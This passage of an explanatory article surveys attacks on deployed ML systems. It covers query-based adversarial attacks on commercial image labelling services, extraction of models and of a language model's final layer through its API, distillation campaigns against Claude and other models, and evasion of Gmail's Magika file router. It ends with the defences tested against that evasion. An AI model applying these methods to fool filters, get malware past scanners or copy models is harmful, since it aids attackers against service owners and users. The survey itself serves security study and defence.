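g = (1/2nσ) Σ [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] u_i,

where σ sets the size of the step. Random patterns over so many pixels are almost perpendicular to each other, so each pair of queries adds mostly new information. The attacker then moves every pixel slightly according to the sign of g and repeats the process with new patterns, staying within the perturbation budget.

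They tested this on Inception-v3 with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and chose a random wrong class as the target for each one. The attack could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range. The table shows how much the attack depends on what the model returns. The last column gives the cost of the median number of queries at Clarifai's 2018 price.

| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
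|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $22 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $113 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

When the attacker could see all of the model's scores, the median attack used about 2% of the queries needed to measure every slope once. Such a rough estimate is enough because it only has to get somewhat more than half of the slopes' signs right, which is also why a poor substitute model is enough.

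If the model returns only some of its scores, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image while keeping the target as the top label. If the model returns no scores, the attacker estimates one by adding random noise to many copies of the image and counting how many keep the target label, which is why the attack in the last row needs so many queries.

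Some attacks that use scores don't estimate the gradient. One of these, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), has fewer than 20 lines of code. It picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds or subtracts a small step in that direction, and keeps the change if it makes the model less confident in the correct answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also made Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels photographs, return a wrong label of their choice. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this took about 20,000 queries for one image. Attackers who combine queries with substitute models can succeed with far fewer. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack with 20 substitutes changed the service's top label for 91 of 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries. This task was easier,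 though, because any wrong label counted.

### When the model returns only a label

An attacker can locate the decision boundary from a series of yes-or-no answers, as in the earlier search for the toy model's payment limits, though a single answer gives no information about slopes. For the sender of the blocked $3,000 payment, whose limit is $125, twelve pass-or-block answers for amounts between $0 and $3,000 narrow the limit to a 73-cent range.

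With an image, the attacker chooses a direction d and uses the same kind of search to find the distance g(d) that the image has to move in that direction before its label changes. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, then

g(d) = R / cos θ,

where R is the shortest distance to the boundary and θ is the angle between d and the shortest route. That route follows the gradient. So by comparing distances, the attacker can tell which of two directions is closer to the gradient without ever seeing a score.

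The Boundary Attack, published in 2018, starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and takes random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original while the model still gets it wrong. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, the attack needs up to 1.2 million queries per image.

HopSkipJump, from 2020, estimates the direction that leads straight across the decision boundary. The attacker finds an image on the boundary, makes many small random changes to it, and queries the model about each. The attacker then adds up the changes that make the model misclassify the image and subtracts the others. This cancels most of the randomness, and the result points roughly along the gradient. The attacker moves the image in that direction, searches back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary, and repeats.

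RayS, also from 2020, simplifies the search by moving every colour value by the same amount, either up or down. A direction is then a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker starts with all pluses, measures the distance to the boundary, flips the signs in half of the image and keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer. The attacker then tries the other half, followed by quarters, eighths and so on. Starting with large blocks helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have slopes with the same sign. Ideally, the search ends with the pattern of signs that the fast gradient sign method would calculate from the weights.

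Label-only attacks still have a reputation for needing many queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (June 2026) says that they often need up to tens of thousands of very similar ones.

### Fooling image services with about 20 queries

For some tasks, attackers now need far fewer queries than that. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) that earlier attacks waste queries by starting in a poor direction. Their attack, DPAttack, calculates its starting direction from the image alone, without queries, training data or a substitute model. It divides the image into small square blocks and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from smooth shading to fine stripes, much as JPEG compression does. It then measures how much the strength of each pattern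 varies from block to block, and generates random noise that varies in the same way. The signs of this noise are the starting direction. Because coarse patterns vary most in photographs, the signs form patches instead of fine speckles.

The theory is that image classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs. The evidence is mixed. In ViT-B-32, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for colour. In ResNet-50, it was over 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, and the networks are much more sensitive to brightness than to colour.

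The starting direction nevertheless works well on ResNet-50. On average, the boundary was 0.078 away, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. It was 0.315 to 0.363 away when the attack started with random noise or another photograph, and 0.518 away with the all-plus start of RayS. For two simpler patterns, the average was 0.108 with alternating blocks of signs and 0.091 with coloured squares. The patchiness of the pattern may therefore matter most, and matching the photograph's frequencies may help only a little more.

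DPAttack then flips signs, as RayS does, but it flips groups of unbroken runs of equal signs in the starting pattern. An image with about 150,000 values has only 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the size of the blocks. RayS instead cuts the image into fixed halves and quarters that ignore the patches, so a single flip often improves some pixels and makes others worse. DPAttack also saves queries by first trying each flip at the best distance found so far. If the model gives the correct label there, the flip is no improvement, and the attack doesn't need to measure its exact distance.

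The attack's starting direction seems to matter more than how it groups signs. With up to 500 queries, the full attack fooled ViT-B-32 on 85.5% of images. The success rate fell to 77.0% when the attack used fixed cuts and to 70.5% when it started from random noise.

With changes of up to 5% of the pixel range, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55.0% of 200 images within 50 queries. RayS succeeded on 16.5%, and ADBA, a 2025 refinement of RayS, succeeded on 22.5%. The gap was smaller at 1,000 queries, with success rates of 97.5% for DPAttack, 89.5% for RayS and 93.5% for ADBA.

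Liu and colleagues then tested four commercial services that label photographs. They used one version of DPAttack with a fixed block size and another that chooses the block size for each image, which takes about 15 extra queries. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The percentages in the headings are the perturbation budgets.

| Service | ADBA, 5% | DPAttack, same block size, 5% | DPAttack, chosen block size, 5% | DPAttack, chosen block size, 10% |
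|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 90% (38) | 100% (20) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (28) | 91% (23) | 100% (19) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 67% (15) | 75% (20) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 88% (13) | 90% (20) | 99% (16) |

With the 10% budget, the version with a single block size needed even fewer queries, 8 to 14 on average, and succeeded on 94% to 100% of images. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 20 queries would cost less than five cents.

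Oddly, the commercial services were easier to fool than the laboratory models. With the same 5% budget and up to 50 queries, the version of the attack that chooses the block size fooled six other ImageNet networks on 18.5% to 65.0% of images. One likely reason is that an attack counts as a success whenever the top label changes, and a service with thousands of overlapping labels might just replace one reasonable description with another. Getting a violent picture past a content filter could therefore be harder than these figures suggest.

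DPAttack can target object detectors, which mark where things are in a picture, as well as models that label whole images. With up to 50 queries, a version of it spoiled the output of an object detector for 43.5% of images, compared with 17.0% for ADBA. With some random noise added to its queries, DPAttack also got past a defence that watches for suspicious series of queries.

### Choosing the wrong label

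DPAttack's starting direction leads towards a wrong label, but not one the attacker has chosen. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how much harder it is to get a chosen label. They took an ImageNet photograph, picked a target class and moved every colour value up or down towards its value in another photograph. When the other photograph was from the target class, 10.12% of these directions reached that class at some distance, compared with 0.52% when it was from a different class. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with only ten classes, the figures were 38.66% and 21.48%.

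A label-only attacker can use many queries just to find a direction that produces the target label. GuidedRay speeds up this search by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to a photograph of the target class. Each variant gives a different direction, which the attacker tests with a single query. Once one produces the target label, the attacker switches to RayS's sign flips to make the change smaller.

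With 5,000 queries per image, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump and 0% for RayS. The perturbation budget was 20% of the range, four times the smaller budget in the tests on commercial services. With 30 example photographs of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%.

This extra work for the attacker helps protect a service with a thousand possible answers, but not a content filter that only allows or blocks an image. The filter has the same weakness as the malware detector mentioned earlier.

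### What the query counts leave out

Query counts can be misleading because researchers usually average them over successful attacks only. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images will therefore look efficient. In the ResNet-50 tests with a limit of 1,000 queries, one version of an older attack called Bounce had a median of 8 queries, while DPAttack had a median of 36. But Bounce fooled the model on just 22.0% of images, compared with 97.5% for DPAttack. The averages for the commercial services also exclude failures, so the figure of 20 queries for Tencent leaves out the quarter of images on which the attack failed.

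Comparisons between attacks can also be unfair. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that some papers compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. When they gave one of the older attacks access to substitute models, the newer paper's claim to be better no longer held. DPAttack's comparison with ADBA avoids this problem, since both see only labels. Its comparison with HopSkipJump is less informative because the test limited the largest change to any single value. Suya and colleagues note that attacks that estimate gradients, as HopSkipJump does, tend to do better at minimising the size of the change than at staying within a fixed limit of this kind. In this test, HopSkipJump fooled ResNet-50 on only about a fifth of images, even with 5,000 queries.

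They also found that some settings have been studied less than others. For services that return scores for only the top few classes, they built an attack that beat all previous ones for that setting but did worse than attacks that use no scores. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so this gap must come from a lack of research and not from any real advantage for the defender. A low attack success rate in a little-studied setting is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

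A successful attack may also produce an image that is useless in practice. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, altered pictures of cats until a classifier called them dogs, then checked whether the pictures survived JPEG compression and whether software or people could spot the changes. They compared four attacks that use scores:

- SimBA is the method of Guo and colleagues, applied to single pixels.
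- SimBA-DCT is the same method applied to wave patterns across the image.
- The Square Attack adds coloured squares at random and keeps those that help.
- ECLIPSE, their own attack, measures slopes at a sample of pixels and blurs the results, so that each measurement also guides changes to the pixels around it. A local model helps it choose which pixels to sample.

The test of automatic detection used a separate classifier for each attack, trained to tell altered images from originals by their frequencies. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the last column, 127 people rated how altered the images looked.

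| Attack | Lost under 0.3 of the "dog" score when compressed | Lost under 0.05 | Detection score | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

The paper concludes that ECLIPSE succeeds in 89% of cases after compression, but that figure overstates its success. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image whose score drops by almost 0.3 during compression may no longer be classified as a dog. By the stricter measure, fewer than one in five images still succeeded after compression. ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries. The Square Attack needed fewer, but its images were the easiest for both the software and people to spot.

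The survey used a budget of 5%, and most participants rated changes from the Square Attack and SimBA as "very much visible", so a change within a budget of this size can still be easy to see. Liu and colleagues say that DPAttack's images look about as altered as those of RayS and ADBA, which also shift whole blocks of pixels by the same amount. A person might well notice such changes, but that helps only if someone looks at the image as part of the decision process.

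The compression results are also less reassuring than they seem, because Panebianco and colleagues compressed the images only after the attack had finished. If a service compresses every upload, its answers to the attacker's queries reflect the compression, so the attacker keeps only the changes that survive it. Compression is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who prepares an image on one system and uses it on another.

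## Can a model be copied through its interface?

An attacker who fools a model one image at a time needs new queries for every image. In model extraction, the attacker instead uses queries to rebuild the model, and can then develop attacks on their own computer.

Someone might copy a model to replace it or to predict its answers. A replacement, whether for selling a competing service or for avoiding payment for the original, needs roughly the same accuracy, which is the share of inputs a model gets right. Predicting what the original will do with a particular input requires a copy that gives the same answers, including the mistakes. This is measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models agree. If a fraud model and its copy each classify 90% of payments correctly, they agree on every payment when they make the same mistakes, but on only 80% when they have no mistakes in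 common.

### Four queries for the toy model

Suppose the toy fraud model runs on a service that accepts any three numbers and returns the score. An attacker sends four queries:

| Query (a, b, c) | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2315 | −1.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3100 | −0.8 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.0759 | −2.5 |

The last column converts each p back into z. The first row gives the model's constant, −2. Each of the other rows raises one feature by one unit, so subtracting −2 from their z values gives the three weights, 0.8, 1.2 and −0.5. The weights are exact if the scores are unrounded, and accurate to within 0.001 if the scores have four decimals. These four scores reveal both the boundary and the scale of the weights, while the 36 pass-or-block answers in the earlier search revealed only the boundary.

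Rounding the scores to two decimals does little to stop the copying. The attacker now sees 0.12, 0.23, 0.31 and 0.08, and calculates weights of 0.78, 1.19 and −0.45. For the one-year-old account, the copy gives limits of about $3,115, $1,594 and $74 for three payments in an hour, compared with real limits of $3,125, $1,625 and $125. A sender who relied on the copy would get all three payments through and move about $4,780 instead of almost $4,875. The sender is a little lucky, because rounding could also have put the estimates above the real limits.

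*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced this attack on commercial prediction services. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it. In the paper's local tests, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy matched its original on all the inputs tested. At Google's prices, copying one of these models would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training. The attacker can send all the queries in one batch because none depends on an earlier answer.

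They then copied models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon and BigML, a smaller prediction service. All four copies matched their targets on every tested input.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
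| BigML | Decision tree | Credit applications | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The decision trees needed a different method because a tree's score does not change smoothly with the input. A tree sends each input through a series of tests to an endpoint, and each endpoint has its own label and confidence value. The attacker can recognise an endpoint by that value, and works out which tests lead to it by changing one feature at a time and noting when the value changes.

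A model can still be copied if its interface returns only labels, which is the obvious countermeasure. Tramèr and colleagues extended Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers to this case and made copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs. These attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that received more than labels.

### Why a large network is harder to copy

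Each score from a logistic regression gives the attacker a linear equation, and enough of these equations determine the model's weights. A neural network's equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that reproduce its outputs, and may find the wrong ones. For a small network with 2,225 weights, Tramèr and colleagues built a copy that agreed with the original on 98.68% of test data using one query per weight, and on 99.96% using five. At five queries per weight, copying a network with a billion weights would take five billion queries.

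Later attacks recovered the weights of some small networks almost exactly. Most relied on the ReLU, a component that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is linear in pieces, and the places where the pieces meet give information about the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* why these attacks don't work on commercial language models. Those models are far larger, contain other kinds of component and return numbers of limited precision. They also take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so an attacker can't increase an input by a small amount, such as 0.1, to measure a slope.

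### Stealing one layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues therefore targeted only the last layer. To choose the next token, a language model first computes a list of h numbers, its hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to get a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models.

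An attacker can use this difference in size to recover the layer almost completely. Every list of scores is a linear combination of the same h columns of W. If the attacker collects the scores for many random prompts, the first h lists are normally independent and every later list is a combination of them, so the number of independent lists is h. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the correct size. A standard matrix decomposition of the same lists then gives W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, so the attacker has the real layer except for a change of coordinates.

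Commercial services did not return the full list of scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a word out of the answer. An attacker can add the same large bias B to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five next to R, the token that was already the likeliest. If y stands for a returned log-probability and z for a hidden score, then for each of the four tokens

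z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query reveals four tokens' scores relative to R, so 25,000 queries reveal the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens on one prompt. The researchers tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

| Model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
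| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers copied the layer itself only for ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack is about ten times cheaper when a user can both set biases and see log-probabilities, so one suggested defence was to forbid using the two together. Hiding the log-probabilities altogether would not have been enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the model's answer. This is the same kind of search that found the payment limits, and the best version takes 3.7 queries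 per score, compared with a quarter of a query with log-probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. Still, their attack was the first to extract exact information about the weights of a deployed language model of this type through its interface.

### Which claims about copying are comparable

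Most research on copying larger models gives up on the weights and trains a new model on the target's answers. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, found 97 papers on copying behaviour, 47 of them about image classifiers. They argue that a comparison between two attacks is fair only if both assume that the attacker knows the same things:

- **Data.** The attacker may have images like those the target was trained on, different images of the same kind of subject, unrelated images or no real images.
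- **Answers.** The target may return labels, scores or explanations of its decisions.
- **Design.** The copy may or may not have the same architecture as the target.

That makes 24 combinations. The most common one, with unrelated images, labels only and a different architecture, has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none. Papers within one group can be compared only if they report the same measures on the same test images, and no measure appears in all 47 papers. Transfer rates are the hardest to compare, because the largest change allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across the 12 papers the review lists.

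It is also hard to tell what these results mean for a commercial service. All but two of the 47 papers tested their attacks on MNIST, on a similar collection of clothing pictures or on CIFAR-10, and none tried to copy a vision transformer, a common modern design. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but attacks without real images often took millions, or at least 100 for each image in the target's training set. In a survey of practitioners cited by the review, outsiders usually couldn't query a company's models at all, and some models allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. But unlimited access was the second most common answer, so a large query count rules out only some targets.

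### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Companies often distil their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distilling another company's model without permission is a form of extraction that copies the model's behaviour without revealing its weights.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that get around the American companies' regional restrictions.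 It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google reported a smaller attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher numbers:

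| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

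Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

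The accusers object to the false accounts, the breach of the terms of use and the scale, not to distillation itself. The agencies call distillation legitimate and useful, and Anthropic says that leading AI companies routinely distil their own models.

It is harder to say how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, and Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on it. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, said Washington's beliefs about China's rise in AI are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

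The published figures can't settle this. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that they don't measure how widespread the practice is in China. An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot showed those customers Claude's answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but both came out months after the first versions of those DeepSeek models, so they could only have contributed to later versions.

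The evidence is mixed on how much a student model learns from another model's outputs. In a study by Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Oliynyk and colleagues, open models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but remained much less accurate about facts. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it gives no numbers. The difference may come from the training data. Several of the 2026 campaigns tried to get Claude's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, and reasoning gives a student more information than an answer does, much as a score gives an attacker more information than a label. Only a Chinese model's developer could measure the effect of the distilled data directly, by training the same model with and without it.

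### What a copy is worth to an attacker

An exact copy of a model is as useful as white-box access, because the attacker can plan an evasion without querying the target again. Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries copying saves in a different attack, which reconstructs the faces in a face recognition model's training data. Attacking the model directly takes about 20,600 queries for one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. They copied the model with 41,216 queries and reconstructed all 40 faces offline.

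For evasion, a substitute model only needs to imitate the target's decision boundary, so an inexact copy is enough. The copy can also cover just part of what the target does. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Okada and colleagues, who copied an image classifier's behaviour for only some of its classes and got a better copy of that part from the same number of queries.

An attacker who distills a language model holds the student's weights, but any adversarial input they find with the student still has to transfer to the teacher. The campaigns in the advisory and in Anthropic's reports were instead meant to build competing products. They could still matter to someone who wants an answer that the teacher refuses to give. Anthropic says that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student, so that person may be able to ask the student instead.

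Copying a model is a lot of work if the attacker only wants to change one decision. DPAttack needed about 20 queries to change a commercial service's label for a photograph, while copying an image classifier often takes 10,000 to 50,000. A copy makes more sense if the attacker wants to change many decisions before the owner retrains the model, or risks something with every query. Card fraudsters are in that position, but they would need a merchant account to see the scores.

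## What happens when the model is one part of a larger system?

In a larger system, one model may choose which checks an input goes through before another makes the final decision, and fooling the first model can be enough for an attack to succeed. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues showed this with Gmail's malware scanning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Most of them worked at Google, and the Gmail team gave them permission in advance.

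### How Gmail checks an attachment

By 2020, Gmail's malware scanner was processing more than 300 billion attachments a week, according to Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020). Its fastest check looks for signatures, or patterns found in known malware. But 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocked differed from one day to the next, so Google also uses scanners that specialise in one type of file. The scanner for Office documents takes each document apart, extracts its macros (small programs inside it), undoes attempts to disguise their code and passes the results to a neural network.

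Scanners like this are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment. The pipeline that Nasr and colleagues describe therefore has three stages:

1. A fast scan looks for signatures.
2. If it finds none, a router works out what type of file the attachment is.
3. A scanner that specialises in that type examines the file.

A small neural network called Magika does part of the routing. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained it on 24 million files of 113 types, which it identifies with an average score of 99% on a measure that combines missed files and false matches. It takes about six milliseconds per file because it reads only 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Google reported in *Magika* (2024), the blog post announcing the model's release, that the model let it run its specialised document scanners on 11% more files. The model therefore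 made Gmail safer against ordinary malware.

If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that looks for the wrong things. The PDF scanner may be excellent, but it never receives the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs, that the other scanners catch 5% of them, and that the router sends a share r of them to the right place. The share caught is

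0.99r + 0.05(1 − r).

When r is 0.99, Gmail catches 98% of malicious PDFs. If an attacker lowers r to 0.1, Gmail catches 14%, and improving the PDF scanner from 99% to 99.9% would raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Routing was a weak point long before anyone used a neural network for it. Most older tools identify files with handwritten rules, and Fratantonio and colleagues found that putting spaces around an equals sign was enough to make one of these tools label a line of JavaScript as plain text. Attackers also use polyglots, which are files that are valid in two or more formats. In *Where the Polyglots Are* (2024), Koch, Dixon and colleagues searched public reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attacks that used polyglots, as well as 30 of the files themselves. They also cite a test in which four commercial security tools missed all 199 malicious files that were both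 a JPEG picture and a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that the tools identified the files as pictures and never examined the programs.

### Changing a file without breaking it

When the study began, Gmail used the same weights that Google had published. Nasr and colleagues suspected this and sent a few files through Gmail to check that its model behaved like the public version. An attacker who made the same guess would have had white-box access to a model inside an otherwise closed system.

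The attacker uses the gradient to estimate which bytes matter most and which replacements might help. They try a batch of these replacements on their own copy of Magika, keep the best one and repeat. The attack can't adjust a byte slightly, as it would a pixel, because neighbouring byte values can have unrelated meanings. Nasr and colleagues adapted this attack from a method for finding text that makes language models misbehave.

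The first experiment did not check whether the altered files would still work. Changing five bytes in each of 1,130 test files, ten of each type, made Magika misidentify 90% of them. Even in a file of several megabytes, five bytes are 0.3% of what Magika reads, and the attacker can ignore the rest of the file.

A malicious file is useless if it no longer opens. The recipient's computer must choose the right program for it, often by looking for a fixed marker at the start, and that program must be able to read the file's structure. But most formats allow content that programs ignore, such as comments. According to Nasr and colleagues, an attacker can make room for more than 1,000 ignored bytes near the start of a file in most common binary formats.

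The researchers repeated the attack on PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and Linux program files, changing only bytes that don't affect how the file works. With up to 13 changed bytes, 90% of the attacks succeeded, and with no limit all of them did. Office files needed the most changes. The Gmail test was the only one in which they confirmed that the malware still worked. For the other formats, the evidence is that the changes are designed to keep the file valid.

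The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Nobody reads the comments inside a PDF, so changing 1,000 bytes there is no more conspicuous than changing ten. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the number mainly to compare defences.

### Getting a file through Gmail

To test the whole pipeline, Nasr and colleagues chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, so that the signature check wouldn't stop it. They altered it until neither Magika nor the traditional tools identified it as a PDF. They also removed ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail also applies rules based on file names. It refuses any file ending in ".exe" and appears to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner, however Magika classifies it. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account the researchers controlled.

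A simple rule about file names restricted the attack more than the neural network did. The missing extension makes the attack less useful because some computers can't open the file without one. It opened normally in the PDF viewer on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename it.

The paper describes the delivery of one file and gives no success rate for the whole pipeline. The 90% figure is only for fooling Magika. A file that fools Magika must still get past the signatures, the other routing tools and whichever scanner it reaches.

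### Hiding the weights

An obvious remedy is to stop using the published weights. Nasr and colleagues tested several ways of keeping the production model private. They assumed that the attacker still knew its general design, could collect similar files and could train substitute models. The attacker then depends on transfer, meaning that attacks developed on the substitutes must also work on the production model.

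The simplest substitute is the same model trained again from a different random starting point. With one substitute and ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 35% of the time, compared with at least 90% for an attacker who had the weights. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. Adding even one more substitute noticeably raised the success rate, and with more of them the attack became almost as effective as one that used the weights.

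A serious attacker could afford this. Fratantonio and colleagues trained Magika in just under seven days on a single consumer graphics card, so someone with ten such cards could train ten substitutes in a week. The model was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the data, so an attacker could probably stop training much earlier.

Nasr and colleagues then made the private model differ from the public one in other ways:

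- **Design.** Changing the number and size of the layers made it harder to attack the model with a single substitute. The attacker did better with a mixture of designs.
- **Choice of bytes.** The private model read a slightly different selection of bytes from each file. This also worked well against a single substitute, but attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen selections had a success rate above 90%. They needed fewer if they first used queries to narrow down which bytes the private model was reading.
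- **Direction of the gradient.** Google could publish a decoy, a version of the model whose gradients point in different directions from the private model's. To make one, the researchers continued training the public model to minimise its errors plus λ times the similarity between the two models' gradients, where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The decoy was still accurate, and it misled attackers who relied on it alone. Attackers who knew the procedure made more decoys in the same way and used them all together.

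Adversarial training, which means training the private model on altered files with their correct labels, helped the model resist changes of up to the number of bytes used in training, but larger changes succeeded almost every time. It also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when training used ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when it used 15. Google's systems route hundreds of billions of files a week, so losing two percentage points could mean billions more mistakes. The exact number would depend on the mix of files, since the test set had equal numbers of every type.

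### Why a secret key worked better

The defence that Gmail adopted uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common encryption method that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks using a secret key. Full AES scrambles each block in at least ten rounds. The defended model splits the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks, applies a single round to each and classifies the result. It trains on files scrambled with the same key, so it learns what each file type looks like after scrambling.

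This is possible because identical blocks always produce identical scrambled blocks, so PDFs that share a pattern before scrambling still share one afterward. One round also keeps some of the structure within each block. In a standard round, changing one of a block's 16 bytes affects only four bytes, but after two rounds it affects all 16. That probably explains why accuracy fell when Nasr and colleagues added more rounds. A single round adds less than a microsecond per file.

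They tested this defence against an attacker with 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key. The attacker succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. Training those substitutes at the original speed would take almost ten years on one graphics card, or five weeks on a hundred.

Hiding the weights works less well because they aren't random. An attacker who collects similar training data can train a substitute that approximates the private model reasonably well, and several substitutes together approximate it better. Hiding which bytes the model reads has a similar problem, because the number of sensible choices is limited and neighbouring ones are nearly alike.

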